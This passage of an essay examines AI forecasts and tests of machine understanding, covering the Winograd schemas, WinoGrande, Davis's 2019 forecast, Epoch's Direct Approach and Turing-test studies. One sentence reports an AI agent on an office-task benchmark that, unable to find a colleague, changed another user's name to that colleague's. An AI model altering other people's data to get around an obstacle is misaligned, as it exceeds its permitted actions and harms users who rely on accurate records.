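1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa (an improved version of BERT) on 6,000 of the questions, discarded those, and used the model to turn each remaining question into a vector.
2. They trained a very simple classifier on 10,000 of the vectors, chosen at random, to predict whether the right answer was the first or the second option. The classifier then made predictions for the questions it had not seen. They did this 64 times with different random samples.
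3. They scored each question by the share of these predictions that were right, and removed the 500 highest-scoring questions among those at 75% or above.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until fewer than 500 questions reached the threshold.

The filter removed a pair of sentences in which William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak (or strong). A program can solve this pair by matching the unflattering word to the unflattering description. The filter kept a pair in which Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less (or more) time to get ready for school.

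The filter left 12,282 questions. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, including many that the filter had rejected, while people scored 94.0%. The human score slightly overstates people's performance because it is the majority vote of three workers. RoBERTa's score may be slightly too low, since the filter removed questions that RoBERTa's own vectors made easy. The gap had shrunk to less than three points by 2021, when the best model scored 91.3%.

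Kocijan and colleagues also found that many WinoGrande questions were not proper schemas. More than half of the questions in the filtered set no longer had their twin. In one question, the reader must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, but the text has already mentioned "the square tablecloths".

### Stricter marking

If a model works out what the pronoun refers to, it should get both sentences of a pair right. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave credit only when a model did so. Under this scoring, the accuracy of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande fell from 89.7% to 79.4% on the original schemas, and from 71.5% to 58.5% on the WinoGrande questions that still had their paired sentence. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

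These drops look worse than they are. A system that gets each sentence right 89.7% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get both sentences in a pair right about 80% of the time (0.897² ≈ 0.80). Human scores would also fall if both answers had to be right.

In their next and more damaging experiment, Elazar and colleagues deleted both candidates from the sentence, leaving something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and still asked the model to choose between trophy and suitcase. A person could only guess, and would get both versions of a pair right about 25% of the time. The model did so for 40% of the original pairs, so the original collection contains clues that have nothing to do with the situation described. WinoGrande seems to have fewer of these clues, since the model scored only 31% on it.

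Elazar and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and hid the word that differs between the two sentences of a pair, so that the model had to complete "the trophy is too…" with "large" or "small". The best of six models completed 59% of the WinoGrande sentences correctly, but got both sentences right in only 21% of the pairs, so in about three quarters of the pairs it chose the same word whichever noun was there. They conclude that the models perform at random and that the high scores come mostly from fine-tuning. For instance, one of WinoGrande's training questions says that a steel property is harder than a wooden one, which helps with an original Winograd schema about a steel ball crashing through a table.

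I think it goes too far to say that all these models answered "at random", because the same model got 58% of the original pairs right, and still got 55% right after the researchers removed sentences that others had flagged as too easy.

They discount that result because the original schemas contain more accidental clues, but they admit that WinoGrande's sentences are less natural, which may have lowered the models' scores on it.

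Memorisation is a further problem for the original schemas. GPT-3's training text included some of them, and Gevers and colleagues cite a finding that one widely used training collection contains 58% of them. For WinoGrande, they found that memorisation made little difference but rewording did. They paraphrased its questions so that the missing noun came at the end, and every model they tested did worse. Meta's largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, and its older OPT model fell from 69% to 58%. The rewording also required a different scoring method, which may explain some of the drop. The researchers compared the probabilities of the words after the blank for the original questions, and the probabilities of the candidate nouns themselves for the paraphrases.

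The models in this study date from 2022 to 2024, so we can't infer from it how much the far stronger systems of 2026 would lose. Gevers and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-preview and other newer models to help write the paraphrases, but did not test those models on them. New pairs that no model has seen would be an even better test. Davis wrote 60 schemas in 2015 that he had not published by the 2022 review.

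### What a passed test shows

Two of the test's inventors, Davis and Morgenstern, co-wrote that review and accepted that Hofstadter had been right. They had wanted a test that was easy for people, simple to mark, and a measure of common-sense reasoning. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that it met the first two aims but not the third. Davis and Morgenstern had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to as well.

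The review's evidence that the machines lacked common sense varies in strength. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right explanation for the choice, which is a good reason to doubt that they had common sense. The review also lists mistakes by speech transcribers, vision systems and robots, but these are different programs from the ones that solved the schemas, so their mistakes are little evidence about those models. The evidence about language models is also several years old.

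The argument for the Winograd Schema Challenge rested on the premise that only a system that understands could pass it. When a machine passes, one must either accept that it understands or reject the premise. Rejecting the premise is sometimes right, but one can do that with any test. If a machine's passing a test were enough reason to call the test faulty, no machine could ever show that it understands.

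Levesque and colleagues made two claims. The stronger was that anything that answers the questions correctly is almost certainly thinking in the full sense. The weaker, which they preferred, was that it is doing something that we would say shows thinking in people. The weaker claim still holds, but it is of little use to forecasters because it does not imply that the machine can do anything else. They also rejected distorted-digit puzzles (captchas) as a test of thinking, since a program might match people after learning from an enormous database of digits. Critics of the schema results now make the same objection about programs trained on enormous amounts of text.

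If a model picks "the trophy" after researchers have deleted the trophy and the suitcase from the sentence, it is not reasoning about how things fit, and no theory of understanding is needed to see that. Theorists would disagree about how to judge a system that gets both versions right in new sentences, however they are worded. A conceptual role theorist would want to know whether the system draws on the same facts when it plans how to load a van. A situation model theorist would look for an internal state that encodes the sizes. A theorist who thinks meaning requires perception would say that no score on a written test could show whether the system understands. More scores can't resolve this disagreement, because the theorists disagree about what the scores are evidence of. Resolving it would require a theory of understanding and a reason to believe that theory.

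A battery of varied tests is a good way to predict what a machine can do on similar tasks. A shortcut that works on pronouns probably won't work on geometry or a video game, and employers and schools judge people this way without any theory. Such a battery is weaker support for general conclusions, because someone has to decide which abilities to test. Kocijan and colleagues note that only one of the original schemas involves reasoning about what people know of each other's beliefs, and that hardly any involve crafts or farming. A machine may pass a battery with gaps like these and still lack abilities that nearly every person who passes it has.

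### A forecast that waits for test scores

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question that a user named Anthony opened in January 2020 on the forecasting website Metaculus, relies on a battery of this kind. An earlier version, *When will the first AGI be first developed and demonstrated?*, explains that general AI is hard to define and that the question therefore uses established benchmarks. A single unified system has to meet four criteria:

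- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande
- reach the 75th percentile on the SAT, the American college admission test
- play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge

The list includes both the Turing test and the test that Levesque designed to replace it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the Turing-type test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which an opponent tries to expose the machine.

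In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd criterion to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the Atari game. This was his own count, not a ruling by Metaculus, and it is generous. GPT-3 scored below 90% on both the original schemas and WinoGrande. The T5 model that passed 90% on WinoGrande was fine-tuned for the task, though later general-purpose models have probably passed 90% too. The question also requires a single system to meet all the criteria, and Mollick credited three different models.

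The Metaculus community's median date has moved back and forth. It was once 18 October 2025, according to the description of a separate prediction market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* In February 2025 the median was October 2027. By the end of August it was April 2027, with the middle half of the forecasts running from January 2026 to June 2030. It was back at October 2027 two months later, and in July 2026 it was August 2028.

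One trader in the 2025 market bet against "weak AGI" because of the requirement for a unified system and the inclusion of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game from the 1980s. If others reason the same way, the date depends largely on when somebody will get one system to do everything on the list and show that it has. The later date is not a sign that machines had got worse at language or that forecasters had changed their minds about understanding.

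## Ernest Davis's 2019 forecast from the lack of a theory of meaning

Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd schemas, studies how to represent everyday knowledge in computer programs. On 9 August 2019 Robert Long interviewed him for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI and was collecting the views of people who worried relatively little about its risks. In the transcript, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis says it would surprise him if machines matched people "across the board" within fifty years. (He then corrects himself: he will not be surprised, because he will be dead.)

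Long asked what stood in the way. Davis answered that nobody knew how to give computers a basic commonsense understanding of the world or how to represent the meaning of language or visual input, and that there was no good theory of learning. He didn't think current research, by which he meant deep learning and especially "end-to-end" learning, was aimed at these problems. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on examples. In end-to-end learning, one network goes from raw input to final answer without stages that a person designed. Davis thought the field would need a "major turnaround" towards meaning and common sense, and he expected the problems to take decades after that.

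Davis gave no probability for his fifty-year forecast, and "surprised" could mean anything from 20% down to almost zero. He did put the chance that autonomous AI will be one of our major problems within two hundred years at below 1%. Long (2019) leads with that figure in *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*. The figure must depend mostly on Davis's other belief, that people can design such machines to be safe and easy to turn off, because the fifty-year forecast leaves another 150 years for human-level AI to arrive.

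### The argument in steps

Davis was answering questions over the phone, so any reconstruction of his argument adds something to it. This one stays fairly close to what he said:

1. A machine that matches people across the board must have common sense, grasp the meaning of what it reads and sees, and learn well.
2. In 2019 nobody had an adequate theory of any of these.
3. Engineers cannot build a capacity into a machine until they have a theory of it.
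4. So human-level AI has to wait for the theories.
5. Deep learning is not aimed at these problems and is unlikely to solve them, so the field must first change direction.
6. After the change, the work will take decades.
7. So human-level AI within fifty years would be surprising.

Davis never stated the third premise. Without it, the fourth step doesn't follow, because engineers might by chance build a machine that has common sense and be unable to say why it does.

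A more literal reading of Davis avoids the third premise. Apart from the remark about learning, he said that nobody *knows how* to do these things, which may mean only that nobody had yet done them. That was true, but equally true of everything else engineers had not yet built. On this reading the forecast depends on the fifth premise, and Davis needs a reason to think that deep learning would not come to do these things by itself.

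### Why Marcus and Davis thought machines could not read

Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus gave their reasons the next month in a book, *Rebooting AI*. In its fourth chapter, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?* (2019), they discuss a passage from a children's book by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Nine-year-old Almanzo has found a wallet and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson slaps his pocket and shouts that he has lost one with $1,500 in it. He snatches the wallet, counts the money twice and remarks that the boy didn't steal any.

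To understand why Thompson slapped his pocket, a reader has to work out that he thought the wallet was there, that Almanzo's question made him doubt it, and that slapping the pocket was a quick way to check. This takes knowledge that Wilder doesn't supply, such as that people drop things without noticing and can feel a wallet through cloth. Marcus and Davis say that readers combine such knowledge with the text to build a "cognitive model" of the people, objects and events. This is much the same as a situation model.

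In November 2018 they tried the story on a leading question-answering program from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The program correctly answered how much money was in the wallet and whose it was. But when asked what was in the wallet, it answered "counted the money", and when asked who had found it, it answered Thompson.

Marcus and Davis said flatly in the chapter that deep learning would not solve the problem. One reason was a lack of data. Translation programs could learn from huge collections of paired texts, but no collection of questions and answers was nearly as large, and none could cover everything a reader might ask. They also argued that deep learning had no direct way to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, or to reason with background knowledge. They thought cognitive models were so far outside the scope of deep learning that one couldn't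 even ask a deep learning system what would have happened if Thompson had felt a bulge in his pocket where he expected the wallet.

The point about data was fair for programs that learn from questions and answers, but it overlooked programs that learn by predicting ordinary text, where the next word always supplies the correct answer. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, which learned this way, in February 2019. The claim about the bulge was wrong. A chatbot asked that question now will usually reply that Thompson would have thought he still had his wallet. The reply doesn't prove that the chatbot has a cognitive model, but it does answer the kind of question that Marcus and Davis had said was not "even part of the paradigm".

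### Questions that are easy for people

Davis told Long that startling progress on understanding would change his timeline. Asked what such progress would look like, he said he would be impressed by a program that could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it, or by one that could answer all the questions in his paper *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (Davis, 2015).

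School exams test things that people find hard, so no exam asks whether you can fold a watermelon, because every child knows the answer. Davis thought that for the same reason nobody would have written the answer on the web, so a program couldn't look it up. A program could easily find the term for the movement of soil by wind or water, because dozens of pages define "erosion" in those words.

Davis proposed two multiple-choice tests, one for children of about ten and one for people who have taken high-school physics. He named them SQUABU, for "Science QUestions Appraising Basic Understanding". Here are some of his questions, shortened:

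| Question | Answer | Why it might be hard for a program |
|---|---|---|
| Can you fold a watermelon? | No | Too obvious for anyone to have written down |
| Did Mary's canary have any ancestors alive in 1750? | Yes | Needs reasoning about a chain of unknown length |
| When Ed was born, his father was in Boston and his mother in Los Angeles. Where was Ed born? | Los Angeles | Texts seldom spell out where events must take place |
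| George spills a little bleach into his milk. Can he drink the milk if he avoids swallowing the bleach? | No | Combines facts about poisons, dilution and mixed liquids |
| In an experiment that collects oxygen in a glass beaker, what changes if all the glass parts are steel? | Only that nobody can see the gas to measure it | Links chemistry to what an experimenter can see |
| You stand on the moon with the earth overhead. How soon will the earth set? | Never | Combines astronomy with geometry |

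Davis added scenarios that are possible but pointless, such as putting a tomato on top of a watermelon, because a program would soon pick up the pattern if the answer to every odd question were "impossible". He was less sure that any one of these questions would be hard for machines than he was about the Winograd schemas, which he and his colleagues had designed more carefully. He also said he wouldn't be very surprised if, within ten years, programs could solve problems such as whether a farmer's horses are still alive if the farmer died more than 200 years ago.

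### How the forecast has fared

Current chatbots usually answer questions like these correctly. Nobody seems to have published a systematic score for a recent model on the whole SQUABU set. A perfect score would now mean less than in 2015, because the questions have been on the web for eleven years and the paper explains some of the answers. But chatbots also answer questions about unpublished stories, which they can't have memorized, and some accept video. By the standard Davis gave Long, this is at least a large part of the startling progress that he said would change his timeline.

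Some research points the other way. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones, which is close to what the watermelon question tests. However, a model that gives an impossible sentence too high a probability may still answer correctly when asked whether the event could happen. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) reports that people succeed where large language models fail. Results like these apply to the models and materials tested, and may not hold for the best systems a year later because models change quickly.

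Davis has changed his mind about some of this. In *What has surprised me in computer technology* (Davis, 2022), he writes that he did not at all expect programs that learn from large collections of text to beat programs that reason with symbols, and that he still finds it "extremely counterintuitive". He also admits he was "way overconfident" about the Winograd schemas. Before Kocijan's email in May 2019, he had been telling everyone that the schemas were safe until researchers "repented and turned to knowledge-based methods".

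The interview with Long took place three months after that email. So Davis had just seen deep learning make progress on a problem he had thought required a change of direction when he made the same kind of prediction about AI as a whole. One surprise didn't oblige him to drop the view, but it should have made him less confident in the fifth premise.

Davis has continued to test new models. His *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists a study of GPT-4 on mathematics and science problems, which he did with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and an October 2024 follow-up on OpenAI's o1-preview. Davis concluded that o1-preview did "very much" better than GPT-4 had in August 2023, as quoted in a comment on a post by Marcus.

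Even so, Marcus and Davis wrote in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* (January 2025) that many of the problems with common sense they had described in 2015 and 2019 remained unsolved. In Davis's experiments, an OpenAI model answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth, a mistake closely related to the last question in the table. It also confused the upswing of a pendulum with its downswing. Marcus and Davis predicted that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, would not work well without major progress in common sense. They cited a benchmark of 175 office tasks on which the best agent, using Claude 3.5, completed 24%. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

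AI agents now do substantial programming work. This is hard to reconcile with Davis's prediction unless their common sense has also improved a lot. If it has, it improved without the change of direction that Davis said was necessary.

Marcus and Davis reply to this sort of evidence that any one example can be fixed but new ones keep appearing. This is true but only weakly supports a forecast. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on LessWrong, describes how Marcus published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 failed, then wrote a new list of 15 after GPT-3 solved most of them. Someone who selects each new list because current models fail on it will always have a list of failures, whether the models are improving quickly or not at all. A better measure would be how long an expert takes to find a new failure, or how often models fail on new questions that the examiner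 hasn't already tried on a model.

Another defence is that the examples were not meant as predictions. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker treats them as tests of whether the human capacity for language works the way GPT-3 does. He thinks it doesn't, partly because GPT-3 needed far more language than a child does. But he adds that an artificial system can match or exceed a natural one while working differently, as airplanes do. If the examples are evidence only about people, they do little to support a forecast about machines.

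### Must the theory come first?

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, in a passage reprinted in The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, conjectures that every feature of intelligence can "be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". This treats a precise description as sufficient for machine intelligence. Davis's argument depends on the claim that such a description is necessary, which the Dartmouth conjecture doesn't imply.

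The best-known case against the claim is Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, published in March 2019, five months before Davis's interview. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), describes a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of the subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Search and learning, which are general methods that can use more computing power, eventually perform far better. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods that let a machine find and capture that complexity itself.

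If Sutton is right, people can build a machine that understands meaning and has common sense without a theory of either. But he had less evidence for this in language than in games. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and use the results to learn which moves work. Language models later became the example most people have in mind when they cite the essay. Sutton has doubts about them because they depend heavily on text people wrote and learn little from their own experience.

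Many technologies came before the theories that explain them. Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox decades before anyone established that germs cause disease. Evolution produced human brains, including their common sense, without any theory.

Theory sometimes has to come first, since nobody could have arrived at an atomic bomb by tinkering with lumps of metal. Builders seem able to do without one when they can easily tell whether one version is better than the last. With an engine, they can measure how much water it pumps per ton of coal. With a language model, they can use the training penalty, which falls a little each time a change improves the model's predictions. Davis could still argue that this penalty measures the wrong thing, and that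 a model could keep lowering it without ever getting common sense. But that is a claim about what prediction requires, and one has to test it on actual models rather than infer it from the lack of a theory.

Davis no longer seems to hold the third premise. He ended his 2022 essay by saying that, on the current track, we may reach human-level AI "without gaining any significant insights into language, science, rationality, or human cognition". If so, the lack of theories no longer implies a distant date. He meant this as a complaint, because he had hoped since the 1970s that AI and the study of the mind would advance together. Neither that essay nor the one from January 2025 gives a new date.

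A more modest claim still holds, that without a theory nobody knows where a system will fail. *Rebooting AI* gives an example. In August 2018 Google Translate put "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays" into French with *fonctionne*, the verb for a machine that works, instead of *travaille*, the verb for a person. By March 2019 it used the right verb, but the mistake came back when Marcus and Davis removed the full stop or changed "electrician" to "engineer". Nobody could have predicted that removing a full stop would bring back the mistake, whereas an engineer who understands why a bridge stands can say roughly what load will bring it down.

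People make silly mistakes too. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that human world models are messy patterns of thought that only approximate the ideal when they work well. If so, a silly mistake doesn't prove that a machine lacks some special component. But we know from long experience with other people roughly which mistakes to expect from a tired accountant or a five-year-old. Davis wrote in 2015 that no AI program has a "mental age", because its mix of abilities matches no human being who has ever lived, and that still seems right.

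This is a good argument for caution about where to use such systems, since a technology can work and still fail dangerously, as early steam boilers did. As an argument about dates, it depends on the definition of general AI. If a machine must be as dependable as a competent person, unpredictable failures could delay general AI for years after machines can do every task some of the time. The failures may not delay it at all if machines only have to score as well as people on average.

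### Other conclusions from the same ignorance

Others have also based forecasts on the fact that nobody can say what understanding consists of. The most pessimistic forecast comes from Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that machines will never master human dialogue, and so will never have general intelligence. They say a computer can reproduce a capacity only if someone has an adequate mathematical model of it. They think nobody will ever have such a model of conversation, because conversation comes from brains and societies, which are complex systems whose behaviour keeps changing in ways that no equations or sample of past behaviour can capture.

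Landgrebe and Smith's first step is a stronger form of Davis's third premise, and it uses "model" in two senses. If a model must predict what a person will say next in a real conversation, they are probably right that nobody will get an accurate one. But a machine that takes part in a conversation only has to produce one of many acceptable replies, which doesn't require predicting what a particular person would have said. Similarly, meteorologists can easily write a program that generates a realistic year of weather, though they can't predict the weather on a given day next year. If a model is any program that produces acceptable replies, the first step is trivial, but the complexity of brains gives no reason to think such a program is impossible. Marcus and Davis wrote in *Rebooting AI* that they did not think machine reading was impossible.

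Melanie Mitchell, whose later paper with Krakauer came up earlier, draws a conclusion about forecasters. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that because we understand intelligence so poorly, we tend to be overconfident about how soon machines will have it. She describes four fallacies:

- Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. His brother compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.
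- Easy things are easy and hard things are hard. For machines it is often the reverse. Go turned out to be easier for them than charades, which calls for acting and for guessing what other people are thinking.
- Names are descriptions. A programmer who calls a routine "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. The computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced. Mitchell applies the point to benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension".
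- Intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell thinks human intelligence depends on the body and emotions, so matching the brain's computing power may not be enough.

The first three are useful warnings, and the history Mitchell recounts supports them. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. The fourth is different, because whether intelligence needs a body is itself in dispute. Mitchell quotes the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying that understanding documents at a human level would probably take networks with trillions of connections, and that hardware engineers would make that possible. Developers have since built networks with around a trillion connections. These handle documents far better than anything available in 2021, though people still dispute how much they understand.

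Mitchell's paper lists failed predictions by optimists but none by pessimists, and the same habits can mislead pessimists. Someone who sees a machine fail at something easy for a child may conclude that it is decades away from adult abilities, which assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for machines as for people. Her argument is a reason to distrust confident early dates, but it doesn't yield a later date, and she doesn't propose one.

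Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, agreed with Davis that important ideas were missing. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he lists several breakthroughs that human-level AI would need, starting with language and common sense, but he thinks it is impossible to say when they will come. His example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in a September 1933 speech dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell did offer a loose guess, which Mitchell quotes, that superintelligent AI would "probably happen in the lifetime of my children".

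Szilard's case is extreme, and turning his idea into a bomb still took twelve years and an enormous project. But Russell's point does weaken the sixth premise, that the work will take decades once the field has changed direction. Suppose Davis's three missing pieces (meaning, common sense and learning) each take twenty years to find on average, with the same chance of success every year. If researchers can look for all three at once, the chance of finding them all within fifty years is (1 − e^(−50/20))³, or about 77%. If they can't start on one until they have found the previous one, the chance is about 46%. It falls to about 10% if they must find the three in sequence and each takes about 45 years on average. So Davis could expect each problem to take decades and still have no reason to be surprised if human-level AI arrives by 2069.

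## Epoch's Direct Approach, a forecast that needs no theory of understanding

Davis inferred a distant date from the lack of a theory of meaning. Two researchers at Epoch, an institute that tracks trends in AI, tried to forecast a date without such a theory. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) ask how much computation it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert could not tell from a person's. Epoch calls this the Direct Approach.

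Epoch forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't the same as general AI, but Epoch assumes that a model able to write like a skilled researcher for long enough would bring about that much change. Epoch offered the method as an alternative to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which used biological facts, such as the size of the brain, to estimate the computation needed. Cotra's estimates spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, and models of that kind usually make no predictions that can be checked before human-level AI arrives.

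### How long a judge needs

A language model's average training penalty, −log *p* per token, is called its loss. Some of it is unavoidable. Suppose that after "The mug is", people write "leaking" half the time and "empty" the other half. Even a model that knows this pays 0.69 on average (−ln 0.5), because the text doesn't settle which word is coming. A model that gives "leaking" 0.7 and "empty" 0.3 pays 0.78. The 0.69 is the entropy of the human text, and the extra 0.09 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the text and the model. In general:

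loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence of the model from the text

Both terms are in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

The divergence also measures how quickly a judge who knows both sets of probabilities can tell which source wrote a text. Each "empty" favours the human by 0.5 to 0.3, and each "leaking" favours the model by 0.7 to 0.5. If a human is writing, the logarithm of the judge's odds moves towards "human" by an average of 0.09 per choice, which equals the divergence.

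Say the judge starts at even odds and stops once she is 90% confident either way, so at odds of 9 to 1. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. She will stop at the right answer 90% of the time and at the wrong one 10% of the time, so the net evidence when she stops averages 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. If *d* is the divergence per token, she needs on average

tokens ≈ 1.76 / *d*

With *d* = 0.01 that is about 176 tokens. No judge can do better on average, whatever her method. (If the model is writing, the divergence runs in the other direction, but the two are nearly equal when the model is close to human.)

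Real judges don't know the probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence a person takes from each token by a constant "slowdown" factor. A slowdown of 50 has the same effect, on average, as noticing only one clue in fifty. It turns 176 tokens into about 8,800, or roughly 7,500 words.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found this part irritating. He points out that a judge who knew she was slow could correct for it, and that people probably also misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way. He also worries about rare giveaways, like the badly drawn hands in early AI pictures. A model that is nearly perfect apart from an occasional giveaway doesn't fit the idea that evidence builds up steadily.

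### From length to computation to a date

The next step uses a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and its training data. A team at DeepMind fitted this one in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The rest are constants that the team estimated from its own models. *E*, about 1.69 nats per token, is the loss that would remain if *N* and *D* were infinite. Barnett and Besiroglu take *E* to be the entropy of human text, so the other two terms add up to the divergence *d*.

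Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and for any given number of operations there is a best split between a larger model and more text. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, condenses the result into *d* = 1070 / *C*^0.154, where *C* is the number of operations. The first row below uses an outside estimate of GPT-4's training computation.

| Divergence per token | Ideal judge needs | Judge with a slowdown of 50 needs | Operations to train |
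|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (GPT-4, estimated) | 13 tokens | 650 tokens | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.01 | 176 tokens | 8,800 tokens | 5 × 10³² |
| 0.001 | 1,760 tokens | 88,000 tokens | 1 × 10³⁹ |

Because the exponent is so small, doubling the number of tokens a model can produce before a judge can distinguish them from human writing takes about 90 times as much computation, and a tenfold increase takes about three million times as much.

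The forecast needs two more numbers, the slowdown and the length at which a model would be transformative. Barnett and Besiroglu estimated both by asking people at Epoch and averaging the answers. They put the slowdown between about 10 and 289 (the 15th and 85th percentiles), and the required length between 3,129 and 141,714 tokens, from a short paper to a long book. Putting the middle values, about 53 and 21,000 tokens, into the formula gives roughly 10³⁵ operations, ten billion times the largest training run they knew of.

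If the two guesses are independent, the range from the 15th to the 85th percentile covers about 14 orders of magnitude, without counting any doubt about the scaling law. That range is hardly more informative than Cotra's distribution. Barnett's central estimate was narrower, between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations with 2022 algorithms, and he thought 10⁴⁰ was a reasonable hard upper limit.

The Direct Approach combines the distribution with forecasts of better algorithms, cheaper chips and growing budgets to get a date. An early version of the model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2041 and a 75% chance by about 2060. It also gave a 12% chance that transformative AI had already arrived, because some of the guesses implied less computation than developers had already used. The report corrects for this. The date also depends heavily on the economic assumptions. One reader put 10³⁰ and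 10³⁵ operations into a different model of AI investment and research and got dates from 2029 to 2044. With faster progress in algorithms, the range became 2027 to 2033. Barnett thought the most likely outcome was that the framework would prove useless for forecasting, though he suspected that the existing models were even worse.

To measure the slowdown, Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to say, quickly and accurately, when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Liu made a rough estimate from a 2023 online game called "Human or Not?", in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60–70% of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens from each side. That works out at 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge of GPT-4 should get 0.14, so the slowdown is between 5 and 14. The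 game used several bots and players could ask questions, so this isn't a clean measurement. But if the true figure is 10 rather than 53, people are much better judges than Epoch's staff guessed, and the computation required rises about 50,000-fold.

Liu then used the method to argue that the first general AI will not be a scaled-up GPT. He estimates that GPT-4 could pass for human for about 150 words, and that a model that could do so for a 4,000-word paper would cost about 200 years of world economic output at 2023 prices. His conclusion doesn't contradict Barnett and Besiroglu, who say their figure is an upper bound and that developers may well find a cheaper way. But an upper bound that high is little help in predicting when general AI will come.

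### Does passing for human imply competence?

The method depends on the assumption that a model nobody can tell from an expert is at least as competent as the expert, because a judge could use any defect in the model's competence to identify it. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go brilliantly and still be easy to tell from a human. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell from another grandmaster. Most games end well before that, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

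This argument is convincing for an ideal judge and a perfect match, but less so for a slow judge and a near match, because *d* is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a scientific paper are routine. Two models with the same *d* could make errors in different places, one in its choice of adjectives and the other in its results. The effect of a given error rate also depends on the task. A chess program that blunders once in 250 moves still wins many games, whereas a single false step in a 250-line proof makes the proof invalid.

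A human judge also can't always tell from a paper's text whether its claims are true. She can check a proof, given time, but if a paper reports that 14 of 20 mice recovered, rereading it won't show her whether the experiment took place.

The argument also requires text by experts, but the scaling law comes from internet text. A model that perfectly imitated the web would write like the people who write on the web, including their errors.

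The method avoids saying what understanding is, much as Turing did. But someone still has to decide how long a text must be before only a competent writer could have produced it. A good theory of understanding might provide that length, but without one, Barnett and Besiroglu had to poll their colleagues.

### Turing tests on language models

The judge in the Direct Approach only reads, whereas the interrogator in Turing's game can ask questions, which should make her harder to fool. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator goes wrong as often with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. The familiar figures of five minutes and 70% come from his separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

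Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the best-known recent versions of the Turing test. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), each judge chatted online with one partner and then said whether it was a person. Judges identified people as human 66% of the time. They identified GPT-4 as human between 6% and 50% of the time, depending on its instructions. ELIZA, a 1960s program that matches patterns and fills in templates, scored 22%, slightly more than the best version of GPT-3.5. ELIZA is the less capable system, so the score must depend partly on what judges expect a machine to sound like.

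*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) repeated the experiment as a randomised trial with preregistered predictions. After five minutes, judges judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time, so the title slightly overstates the result.

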